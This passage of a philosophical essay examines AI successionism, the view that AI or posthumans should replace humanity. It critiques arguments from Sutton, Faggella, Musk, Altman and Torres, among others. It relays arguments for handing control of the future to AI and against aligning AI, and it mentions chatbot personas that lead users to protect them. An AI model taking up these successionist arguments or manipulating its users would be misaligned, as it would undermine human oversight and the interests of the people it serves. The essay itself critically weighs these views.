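The argument also works only if every step is true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 66% chance, and at 80% each, it has a 41% chance. Step 1 looks less secure than Sutton suggests, because countries can coordinate without a common government. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although that was a much easier case, since the chemicals had substitutes and the profits were small compared with what companies hope to earn from AI. Step 4 is plausible for humans and chimpanzees but less so within a single society, where the cleverest people seldom govern. Sutton can reply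 that the gap between people and superintelligent machines would be more like the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

### Inevitable and welcome

Even if succession were certain, it wouldn't follow that anyone should be glad of it. Everyone expects to die, but few people conclude that they should stop seeing doctors. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that nobody can stop superintelligence now and that he sees no future for humanity except permanent disempowerment, which he calls "not my preferred outcome". Sutton makes much the same prediction, but with pride rather than resignation.

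It is also odd to urge people not to resist what they cannot prevent. Marxists had the same difficulty explaining why anyone should join the party if capitalism was bound to collapse. Marx's answer, in the preface to *Capital*, was that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth pangs. Sutton could similarly argue that resistance might fail to stop the machines and still make the change more violent, or leave it in the hands of whoever was least scrupulous. He seems to have this in mind, since he thinks that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should prefer decentralised cooperation to control based on fear.

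This position is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. If people's choices affect how succession happens, they presumably also affect when it happens, and a delay of two centuries would matter enormously to those alive during it. According to BetaKit, Sutton had put the chance of something resembling human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, which leaves time for such choices.

Some of the people building these systems deny that the outcome is settled. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving". In the same post he urged the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable, and said that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. These statements are in tension, but they are consistent if he means that superintelligence will come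 unless companies change course.

Sutton told Patel that we can regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified, and that this feels to him like a choice. He also said he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel replied, in effect, that Russians before the revolution of 1917 could have said the same. A bad situation is a reason to want improvement, but Sutton needs to show that a particular change would be an improvement.

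### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella doesn't think that any powerful machine would do. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he defines the phrase as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to govern and to determine the future course of life. He looks for two traits above all:

- consciousness, so that the successor has experiences, perhaps far richer than ours
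- autopoiesis, a biologists' term for a system that produces and maintains itself, which Faggella extends to a being that goes on acquiring new powers without limit

The second trait is linked to *potentia*, Faggella's term, taken from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, for all the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going. A bacterium can swim towards sugar. A dog can also recognise its owner and remember where it buried a bone. Humans have added language, medicine and spacecraft. Faggella wants this range of powers to keep growing, whatever kind of being has them. He compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a while. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads *potentia* more mystically, as something like "the spark of life", and takes Faggella to hold that we have a duty to create a superior species and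 then step aside.

A successor could have one trait without the other. One machine might spread across the galaxy and invent a million new technologies but feel nothing, while another might feel intense delight but never learn anything new. If Faggella thinks the first machine is worthless, *potentia* matters only as a means to good experiences, and his argument becomes much like Shiller's. If he thinks it has some worth, he needs to explain why its abilities matter when nobody enjoys or benefits from them. Requiring both traits lets him avoid endorsing the unfeeling machine, but it doesn't explain why we should want *potentia* for its own sake.

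His best-known comparison is with horseshoe crabs. If these animals had been able to insist, hundreds of millions of years ago, that all future life stay crab-like, there would have been no music, science or friendship of the kind we know. We are glad they had no such veto. By the same reasoning, he suggests, it would be small-minded of humans to insist that the future stay human.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs supports the modest conclusion that some lives could have more value than ours. Most people think a human life contains more of value than a crab's, and it would be surprising if the scale stopped exactly at us. But horseshoe crabs still exist, and they didn't have to die out or step aside for people to write symphonies. We are also not descended from them. A crab that understood this would have had a good reason to allow other kinds of life, but no reason to want its own kind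 to die out.

People's current treatment of horseshoe crabs is less encouraging. Drug companies draw their blood to test whether injections are safe, because it clots when it meets certain bacterial toxins. They return most of the crabs to the sea, and some of them die. The companies aren't cruel, and the test has protected a great many patients, but this is how a species with far more *potentia* treats one with less when it needs something from it. Faggella would probably agree that this is worrying, and it's one reason he wants a *worthy* successor. But a being's worth in his sense consists of its experiences and powers, and neither guarantees that it would be kind to us.

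Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, includes a series of at least thirty interviews about worthy successors. He titled an early episode, about the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to the episode description, Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design. But the machines' consciousness alone wouldn't be enough reason for us to step aside. If a new family on the street is conscious, the neighbours should treat them decently, but they don't have to move out. Conscious machines would have a claim on us, and stepping aside would be the right response only if we couldn't meet that claim and stay.

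In September 2025, supporters and critics of the idea met at an invitation-only symposium in New York. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, exclaimed there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel observes that this would be a normal thing to say in most circles. In a definition that Torres quotes, Samuel writes that successionists think it wrong to keep AIs down, or even to align them with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors.

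That fits Sutton better than Faggella. Faggella's January 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright includes a part on succession scenarios to avoid, and he wants governments to have some role in building AI, whereas Sutton distrusts central control. Faggella therefore avoids the difficulty about inevitability. If some successors would be worthless, there is good reason to urge people to choose carefully which one they build, and also a reason to wait, since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

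### Page, Musk and Verdon

The dispute over whether preferring humans is a prejudice became famous through an argument about AI between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. The New York Times places it at Musk's birthday celebrations in the Napa Valley in 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a similar argument in 2013. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried that machines might destroy everything people care about, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who treats certain beings as inferior only because they are made of silicon.

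The accusation doesn't quite fit what Musk had said. A man who fears that a stranger will kill him need not think less of strangers. Page would have had a better case against someone who refused any consideration to machines that were conscious and harmless. Musk has since sounded less like Page's opponent, with a remark in October 2026 about humanity as a "biological bootloader", which Torres (2026) discusses in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

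Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote online under the name Beff Jezos, bases a similar view on thermodynamics. He is a founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. Verdon draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends, under some conditions, to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse that energy better. Verdon sees life, markets and AI as steps in this process, and he thinks we should join in by building a civilisation that uses ever more energy. He professes no special loyalty to biological life. Even if England is right about what matter tends to do, it doesn't follow that we should promote it. A forest fire disperses energy much faster than a forest does, but that doesn't make the fire an improvement. If the universe does have such a tendency, it would also continue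 without our help.

### Whether evolution is going anywhere

Sutton, Faggella and Page all assume that the history of the universe has a direction. Listing particles, stars, bacteria, apes and computers in order of appearance makes it seem to have one, but a similar list could end with any recent arrival, such as whales. Most ordinary matter in the universe is still hydrogen and helium and has never taken part in the later stages.

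The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how a trend can appear without any drive behind it. He imagined a drunk who staggers out of a bar with a wall on one side of the pavement and a gutter on the other. Each step is random, but the wall stops him in one direction, so he always ends up in the gutter. Life likewise began about as simple as it could be, so random changes had room to move it only towards greater complexity.

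In a made-up example that shows how strong this effect is, 1,000 lineages all start at complexity 0. At each step, a lineage is as likely to gain a unit as to lose one, except that a lineage at 0 can only gain. After 100 steps, about seven in ten are still within 10 units of the bottom, but the most complex one has typically climbed above 30. An observer in that lineage would probably see history as a steady rise towards their own kind.

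Sutton can fairly reply that technology doesn't develop by a random walk. Engineers want faster computers and keep the designs that work, so progress in computing has a real direction. Gould himself thought that culture changes in a much more directed way than species do. But computing has this direction because people choose it, and they could choose otherwise, which makes the fourth age quite unlike the formation of stars. If Sutton relies on human intentions to explain why machines will improve, he weakens his argument that their improvement continues a cosmic trend.

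When cosmic evolution is described as a series of stages, it resembles a child's development. Early stages seem to exist for the sake of later ones, and stopping partway looks like a failure. But the universe, like a species, has no known adult form to grow into. Planets have no usual age for producing machines, and nothing is wrong with a planet that never does.

A child's development also ends in adulthood, whereas Faggella wants *potentia* to grow without limit. The worthy successor would then have to make way for a worthier one, as Rueda expected of his posthumans, which makes becoming that successor a strange sort of maturity. It is also unclear why humans owe so much to this particular stage, when whatever comes after it may regard it much as we regard the crab.

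A child lives to enjoy being grown up, but a lower rung on the ladder of cosmic evolution gets nothing from a higher one. In Sutton's own sequence of ages, however, each new age has so far added something to the universe and left most of the older things in place. Particles remained after stars formed, and plants still depend on a star. If this pattern continues, designed beings should appear alongside living ones. Species do often drive one another out, but they do so by competing for food and space, not because a new age has arrived.

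### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume noticed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals often move without warning from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. The cosmic argument makes this move twice. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. The universe has developed from simple things to more capable ones.
2. AI will be more capable than humans, so it is the next stage.
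3. Later stages are better than earlier ones.
4. We ought to bring about what is better, or at least not resist it.
5. So we ought to hand the future to AI, even if humans die out.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about facts. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which cosmology cannot establish. T. H. Huxley, the biologist who defended Darwin and was Julian Huxley's grandfather, made this point in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that natural selection had produced thieves as well as philanthropists, so no one could learn from it which to be. He concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, "not on imitating" it.

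A defender can try to support step 3 from experience. Before there were animals, nobody could enjoy anything, and everything we value arrived with the later stages. This is the best argument for trusting the ladder, and it has some force. But suffering arrived with the later stages too, so the record supports only the claim that later stages make both more good and more bad possible. Someone who wants to show that AI would make the universe better still has to look at what AI would be like, just as she would if there had been no earlier stages. Step 4 is also too quick, because an elderly owner is entitled to stay in her house even if a young couple might look after it better.

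The philosopher Shannon Vallor doubts that AI is higher than we are. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares current systems to mirrors. They reflect patterns in what people have already said and done, just as a mirror reflects a face without creating another one. In an essay for the magazine Noema that year, she argued that people who call a machine "superhuman" for outperforming us at tasks have first reduced their idea of a human being to a set of tasks. Sitting with a dying friend, for example, isn't a task that a faster system could do better.

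Sutton would accept part of this. He agrees that today's AI learns from human data, which is why he expects future systems to learn from their own experience and discover things no human knew. Faggella requires consciousness as well as good performance. Vallor's criticism therefore applies better to companies that measure intelligence by the jobs a system can do than to Sutton or Faggella. Her view that humans have to keep deciding what to make of themselves, which follows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is a bigger problem for Sutton. If she is right, no one can discover humanity's role in the universe by studying what came before, because people haven't yet settled that role.

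### Conditions, kinship and power

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes Page's side fairly seriously in *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024). He can imagine artificial successors he would be happy with, but he isn't confident that we would get them by default. They might not be conscious. They might also not be distinct individuals, since a single system running in millions of places could be more like one vast mind than a society. And they might lack curiosity or any interest in art and philosophy, if these turn out to be quirks of how humans evolved. Some optimists expect people and machines to merge, which would avoid the problem, but Alexander doubts this will happen.

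This seems a sensible response to Page, who appears to have assumed that digital minds would turn out well if we left them free. It is less effective against Faggella, who could adopt Alexander's worries as criteria for worthiness. If engineers someday built curious, conscious individuals who painted, Alexander's doubts would be answered. He would then have to rely on the simpler argument that it would still be wrong for them to kill us, which is enough to reject a violent takeover but doesn't apply to a peaceful one.

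Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, objects to the peaceful version as well. In *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she says she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, but doesn't claim that biological humans are essential to value. She wouldn't have her relatives sterilised so that kinder and happier people could take their place. She accepts very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next, and compares this to our evolution from apes. She also imagines chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks the chimps would have been mad to plan for this, however admirable the llamas were.

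The llama example is a better model than Faggella's crabs because it reflects what the proposal would mean for those who would be replaced. Like Williams's loyalty to the species, Panickssery's view gives no reason to anyone who doesn't share the preference. Her exception for gradual change also allows more than it first seems to. If each generation added a little more machinery to its children's brains, and every generation approved, the result after 500 years might be as strange as anything Sutton expects. She could consistently accept that outcome. She would then be defending an unbroken line of descent and consent, and someone might ask why machines could never join it, much as adopted children join a family.

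James Hughes, a transhumanist whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*, now accepts Agar's argument, but only about machines. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still favours the gradual, democratic enhancement of people. He thinks that completely alien machine minds would threaten our autonomy even if they meant well, because we would live under a power we couldn't understand. He says we have no obligation to create beings that will replace, absorb or govern us. People do cooperate all the time with neighbours whose minds they don't understand, as Sutton might answer, but those neighbours are about as strong as they are, and both can go to court.

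A post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, defends handing control to AIs that pursue the good, even if the result would seem alien to us. It argues that the handover only has to be better than the alternative, which may well be poor, and that human values would change a great deal over long periods anyway. It adds that, on many theories, what is objectively valuable is also what we would want after ideal reflection. All this assumes that the AIs would pursue the good, which is hard to ensure. The post's most attractive suggestion is a deal in which present human values govern the space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. People who care about the cosmos would get nearly everything they want, and nobody would have to disappear. If Sutton or Faggella rejected such a deal, they would have to explain why the small remaining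 fraction of the universe was so valuable.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, leaves most of these arguments aside in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) and asks why people find successionism appealing. His explanation is roughly this:

1. People who work on AI, or who watch it improve, find its risks painful to think about.
2. They also want to believe that their work is good and that the future will go well.
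3. The conflict between these beliefs is uncomfortable, and ideas that relieve it spread easily.
4. Successionism relieves it by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

Kulveit adds that AI systems may themselves spread gentler versions of the idea. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious, or talks about a cosmic partnership with its user, can lead the user to protect it, so these personas may last longer than others.

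Kulveit's explanation is plausible, and it would explain why successionism seems more common among people who build AI than among people in other jobs. But it doesn't show that successionism is false, because a comforting belief can also be true, as when a nervous passenger learns that flying is safe. The opposing view could be explained in the same way, since it is exciting to believe that the world is in danger and that you are one of the few who noticed, and this belief also makes your work heroic. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he needs other arguments to show that. His account is most useful as a reason for people to check their own reasoning, especially if they are paid to build what they have concluded is the purpose of the universe.

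### Samuel's new humanism and the Pope's

Samuel says that we need "a new humanism" before the successionists win. In a conversation with Sean Illing, she discusses how their vision borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why AI is a dangerous thing to worship. She is right about the borrowing. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, described a progression similar to Sutton's in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), from matter to life to thought and then to what he called the Omega Point, where everything would converge in God. As with Kulveit's explanation, the religious origin of the vision doesn't show that it is wrong. But Teilhard's belief in God gave him a reason to expect the progression to end well, and Sutton offers no comparable reason.

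The Catholic Church replies to successionism with its traditional teaching that a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God, not from skills or achievements. The Vatican restated this teaching in *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 document on AI, and Pope Leo XIV titled his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, "magnificent humanity". The teaching is a firm defence against Faggella, because no amount of *potentia* could give a machine a better claim than a newborn baby's, but it persuades only those who share the belief.

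Secular humanists have a harder job because they have often based human dignity on reason, and machines might reason better. They could say instead that a person's claims never depended on ranking highest. A woman with dementia keeps her home, her vote and her doctor, even though a healthier tenant might make better use of the house. Most people, religious or not, already accept this principle. It protects humans from being ranked against cleverer successors, and it would also protect conscious machines, if there ever were any, from people who ranked them lower.

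## Torres's charge that replacement is a goal of transhumanism

Few people who look forward to posthumans say, as Shiller does, that humanity should die out. Émile Torres thinks many of them want this anyway, or want something that would lead to it. Earlier critics also feared what posthumans might do to us, but they mostly saw a massacre as a way transhumanism could go wrong rather than as one of its goals.

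### Posthumans as a danger to humans

Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they predict that a new posthuman species would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". They add that ordinary humans might expect this and strike first. They thought this made genocide predictable, so they described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, separates this fear for the species from the more common complaints about inequality and "designer babies".

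Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers that societies already contain people of very different strength and intelligence, and that laws stop one group from enslaving another. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest 10%, but they don't. Bostrom also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species. He expects a range of differently modified people that overlaps with the unmodified.

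This is a good answer for modest enhancements. A woman who lives to 150 still depends on other people, and she can't defeat an army. But tall people have no great advantage over short people, and they would find it hard to run a country without them. Bostrom accepts that a being that could take over the planet, such as a superintelligent machine, is different. He says its creator would have to argue convincingly that launching it was safer than not launching it. In 2005 he called this science fiction, but several companies now say they are trying to build such a machine.

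Bostrom also replies to critics who think that becoming posthuman would itself be degrading. The bioethicist Leon Kass warned that technical mastery of human nature would turn man into "a contented cow", and cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that the rulers in that novel deliberately stunt most people's minds, which is the opposite of enhancement.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that if we stop thinking humans have a special status, weaker humans will lose theirs. Bostrom says "dignity" can mean either a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect or a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both, and that giving them moral status need not take it from anyone else. Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property without taking it from those who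 already had it. This history supports him, but in each case the people who already had power agreed to share it. If posthumans became much more powerful than us, we would depend on them to include us.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres set out a different criticism in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), a paper in the journal *First Monday*. As the encyclopaedia entry *Émile P. Torres* explains, they coined the name from the initials of seven related philosophies:

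- transhumanism
- extropianism, the optimistic and strongly libertarian transhumanism that Max More and others promoted from the late 1980s
- singularitarianism, the view that self-improving machines will soon transform the world and that people should try to bring this about safely
- cosmism, in its modern form a hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and remake it
- rationalism, here the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking and AI
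- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas did much to start the race for artificial general intelligence and draw heavily on twentieth-century eugenics. They want engineers to build systems that have a limited, well-defined purpose and that other people can test properly.

The seven are connected. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce and later did much to shape longtermism. Transhumanism is also linked to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. But neither link shows what a particular person wants now. An effective altruist who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets may have no opinion about colonising the galaxy. In a 2005 paper, Bostrom rejects state eugenics as thoroughly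 discredited and says nobody should impose a single solution on everyone. A critic can still say that freely chosen enhancement might lead to ugly results, but that requires a separate argument.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares eugenics and transhumanism by how much each wants to change. The eugenicists were concerned with groups within the human species. The investor Peter Thiel wants technology that makes people immortal and can "change your whole body". When the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel said yes, but only after hesitating for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel may have been unsure whether transformed people would count as the human race, which philosophers are also unsure about.

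Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, also describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019, and says the article sets out what Torres believed at the time. This is useful evidence that someone could sincerely hold the whole set of views, but weaker evidence about other members, who may have joined for different reasons.

### Create posthumans, then replace humans

In October 2026, Torres described the agenda as having two steps:

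1. Create or become a new posthuman species.
2. Replace humanity with this species.

People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, that posthumans should exist alongside humans, while those who accept both steps hold the replacement view. Bostrom clearly expresses the coexistence view in his 2005 paper, where he hopes for a society that gives rights to everyone who needs them, "flesh or silicon".

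Torres thinks that the coexistence view would lead to replacement in practice. Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for the claim that humanity should go extinct by being replaced with posthumans, and complains that journalists have started to use the term "AI successionism", which covers only one variety. Successionists such as Sutton and Faggella would build autonomous machines that displace us, in Torres's phrase, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". According to Torres, most people in the TESCREAL movement want the posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings, and want an AI that obeys its makers and helps them upload their minds. In Torres's view, these people may strongly object to AI successionism while working towards a world with no biological humans.

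This complaint is fair. A reader who knew only about Sutton could easily assume that everyone who disagrees with him wants humans to stay. But Torres's wider term also blurs a distinction, between becoming posthuman and being replaced by a machine. The difference matters a great deal to a living person, even though *Homo sapiens* disappears in both cases. Moravec, who very much wanted to survive, would have regarded the two as opposites.

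Bostrom and Torres also use the word "posthuman" differently. Bostrom would call a man who is still in good health at 300 posthuman. Such a man would normally still belong to *Homo sapiens*, and if everyone lived as long as he did, the human species would continue. Torres's first step requires a new species. Uploaded minds plausibly qualify, since they have no bodies and couldn't have children with anyone, but people who have only cured ageing don't. So the charge that replacement is a goal fits some transhumanists much better than others, and we can only tell which by reading what they have written.

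### What Altman wrote about the merge

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that humans and machines have already begun to merge, because phones direct what we do and search engines determine what we think. He expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces to arrive unless we destroy ourselves first, and adds that this "probably cannot be stopped". Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI, likewise reads him as saying that the merge is inevitable.

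That part is a forecast, but Altman also gives a reason to prefer a merge. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, so it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about each other. He guesses that people will either become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like.

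In *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (Truthdig, 2026), Torres counts it as extinction whether humans die out or turn into digital beings, because digital beings aren't *Homo sapiens*. Torres therefore calls Altman a pro-extinctionist and compares him to a surgeon who says a painful operation is the only way to make sure the patient dies young.

But in Altman's post, fading away is what a merge is supposed to prevent. He also says the merge could take many forms, including electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Torres replies that friendship isn't a true merge, and that Altman is really thinking of something far more radical. Some evidence supports this. In a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, which Torres quotes, Altman described uploading our brains to the cloud as the "full-on-crazy version" and said he would love it. He later signed up with Nectome,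 a company that hopes to preserve brains so they can be digitised. In 2026 he told the same magazine that winning would mean "people crazy uplevel", and that the science-fiction future would come true "for all of us".

So Altman wants transformation, at least for himself and probably for everyone who would like it. This goal would end the species if everyone uploaded, but he may also accept a merge that doesn't involve uploading. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, he and OpenAI have backed Merge Labs, a company with $252 million to develop links between brains and computers. Someone with such a link would still have a biological brain and body.

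Torres overstates Altman's view of what will happen to people who refuse to merge with AI. The Truthdig article claims that, "according to Altman", AI and the merged people will enslave them. In the interview, Altman said that any version *without* a merge would end with us enslaving the AI or the AI enslaving us. He was talking about a world where nobody merges, and he hasn't predicted or approved of slavery for people who refuse. But he didn't say what would happen to a farmer who stays as she is while her neighbours upload. This is a serious gap in his post, because any plan for "one team" ought to cover people who don't join it.

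### Musk and the bootloader

For more than a decade, Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that runs when someone switches on a computer and starts the main program. His tone has changed over that time. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in Arena, quotes the first two of three posts in which he makes the comparison, and Torres reproduces the third.

| Date | What Musk posted | Kind of statement |
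|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | He hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable | Fear |
| April 2025 | It "increasingly appears" that humanity is one | Forecast |
| October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" | Approval, and perhaps a goal |

Musk's 2026 post is the best evidence for Torres's charge among the statements by company heads. Many people read it as an endorsement of replacement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that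 Musk had recast his old warning while continuing to talk about the risks of AI.

The post says what would count as success *for a bootloader*, which isn't quite saying that humans should die out, and Musk may think that humanity has no choice about being one. A teacher whose school is closing might say that the best result now would be for her pupils to do well elsewhere, without wanting the school to close. Davis also explains that a bootloader stays on the computer after it has finished its job, although it no longer does anything.

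Musk's other remarks from the same year are mixed evidence of whether he wants AI to replace humanity. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* describes an interview with The Economist in which Musk said that humans might not stay in charge of machines much cleverer than they are, just as chimpanzees aren't in charge of us. He put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10 to 20%, and said he could go from exhilaration to terror within a day. His terror suggests that replacement isn't his goal. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If Mowshowitz is right, Musk no longer treats replacement as the worst outcome, which is still a reason for concern even though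 it is different from working to bring replacement about.

Davis goes further than Musk and argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She suggests that humans could have a purpose in the same way that a finch's curved beak has the purpose of cracking nuts, although nobody designed it, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon". The analogy fails. Finches have curved beaks today because those beaks cracked nuts for earlier finches, but building superintelligence never helped early humans have more children. Davis also compares us to immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island and gave up their old culture for their children's sake. Most of those immigrants lived to meet their grandchildren, whereas in her own thought experiment, aliens visit in 10,000 years and find only machines.

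### Ord, Amodei and Yudkowsky

Ord's and Amodei's texts support the charge less well, since Ord only cautiously hopes for transformation and Amodei only mentions it as a possibility. Amodei doesn't state replacement as an aim, and Torres accepts that he would probably never publicly say that our species *should* die out. The case against Amodei therefore depends on what would follow from the future he describes.

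Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a more explicit statement from Yudkowsky, who describes a "happy future" in which people have become digital beings in simulations powered by sunlight. Yudkowsky suggests that these beings could then remove every human from the Earth and keep the planet "as a park". Torres also reports that Yudkowsky would sacrifice "all of humanity" if this were the only reliable way to create the right kind of superintelligent beings.

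The second remark is conditional, so it doesn't show that Yudkowsky plans to replace humanity, and he has spent years trying to persuade people not to build superintelligence under present conditions. But it does show that he would choose splendid successors over humanity if he had to choose between them. Most people would not, and they are entitled to know this about someone whose advice on AI they are considering.

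### Whether posthumans would keep humans

Since most of these people don't say that humans should disappear, much of Torres's case depends on the claim that the first step leads to the second. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once posthumans run the world, humans will be useless to them technologically, scientifically, economically and politically.
2. Humans will go on using finite resources that posthumans could put to uses they consider better.
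3. Beings in charge won't keep a population that is useless and in the way.
4. So humans will soon die out.

The third premise is a prediction about the motives of beings who don't exist yet, and our own behaviour gives mixed evidence for it. People spend large sums on pandas and ruined abbeys, which are of no economic use to them. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because cars and tractors did their work more cheaply. Horses didn't die out, since plenty of people enjoy riding, but most of the population disappeared even though nobody set out to get rid of them.

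Keeping humans might also take very few resources. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If posthumans surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, as the more ambitious transhumanists imagine, they could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose almost no energy. If they cared about us even a little, they would probably do so.

They would have to care about us at least that much, though. Yudkowsky himself made this point in a 2024 essay about superintelligent machines with the wrong values, writing that a billionaire could give you $77 without noticing, but that doesn't mean he will. Torres's argument is most convincing for machines with such values.

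It is less convincing for transformed humans. If a mother uploads her mind and her son doesn't, she presumably won't want anyone to turn his farm into a data centre. In the first generation, nearly every posthuman would have friends and relatives who had stayed human. Those ties might fade over a few centuries as the kinship became more distant, but by then the two groups could have laws and treaties between them. Torres often treats transformed humans and machines as a single posthuman species, but the distinction matters a great deal here.

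Torres also says that some people see *ethical* reasons to get rid of us. Yudkowsky once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Pointing to abundant sunlight is a weaker answer to this worry, because the worry doesn't depend on how many resources we use. A posthuman who believed that a human life was a misfortune might think it kind to let the last humans die without children. Shiller expects the people who stand aside to do so willingly, but a posthuman who held that belief strongly enough might not wait for them to agree.

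### Foreseeing replacement and intending it

One fair test of Torres's charge is whether the speaker would think the plan had failed if posthumans arrived and humans flourished beside them. This test separates aiming at an outcome from merely expecting it. A council might build a bypass knowing that it will probably put the village's only petrol station out of business. If drivers kept stopping there out of loyalty, the councillors would be delighted and the bypass would still have served its purpose, so closing the station was not their aim.

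Shiller would consider it a partial failure if humans survived alongside posthumans, because humans would still be using resources that happier beings could use. Altman would probably be pleased, as would Bostrom in 2005, and there is no reason to think Ord or Amodei would mind. Musk's view is unclear from his post. By this test, replacement is a goal for some writers, but no more than a side effect for most of the people who run AI companies or worry about existential risk.

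Torres could reasonably reply that this isn't much of a defence. The owner of the petrol station can still complain that the council ignored him, when it should at least have asked him first and perhaps paid him. The duty to avoid a side effect is much greater when that side effect is the end of the human species. If, to use invented figures, there were a 50% chance that a company's work would lead to posthumans who run the world, and a 40% chance that humans would then die out, the chance of replacement would be 20%. That is higher than Ord's estimate of one in six for *all* existential catastrophes this century. Someone who accepted those odds and carried on could be acting very badly even if she sincerely wanted humans to survive.

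Torres could make a better criticism by arguing that the transhumanists' plan would probably get rid of us. That wouldn't require showing what anyone secretly wants, and transhumanists could respond by changing the plan. If they are accused of wanting us gone, they can only deny it, and their critics need not believe them.

### Replies from the people Torres criticises

The transhumanist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to the TESCREAL idea in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argue that the idea works like a conspiracy theory because it treats friendships and shared interests among quite different groups as signs of a single project. They also say the acronym leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hopes for technology. Hughes's own views support their argument, since he favors enhancing people but sees no duty to build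 machines that would replace them.

Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism as a member of that movement, made a related objection in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, arguing that people in the seven philosophies disagree about nearly everything important, including whether anyone should build advanced AI. Torres has an answer in the October 2026 article, which acknowledges a major dispute within the wider movement and claims only that its members agree that posthumans should take over. But that claim is false of some effective altruists, who care mostly about poverty or chicken welfare, and probably true of many singularitarians. Because the acronym covers both groups, readers can easily forget which one the evidence is about.

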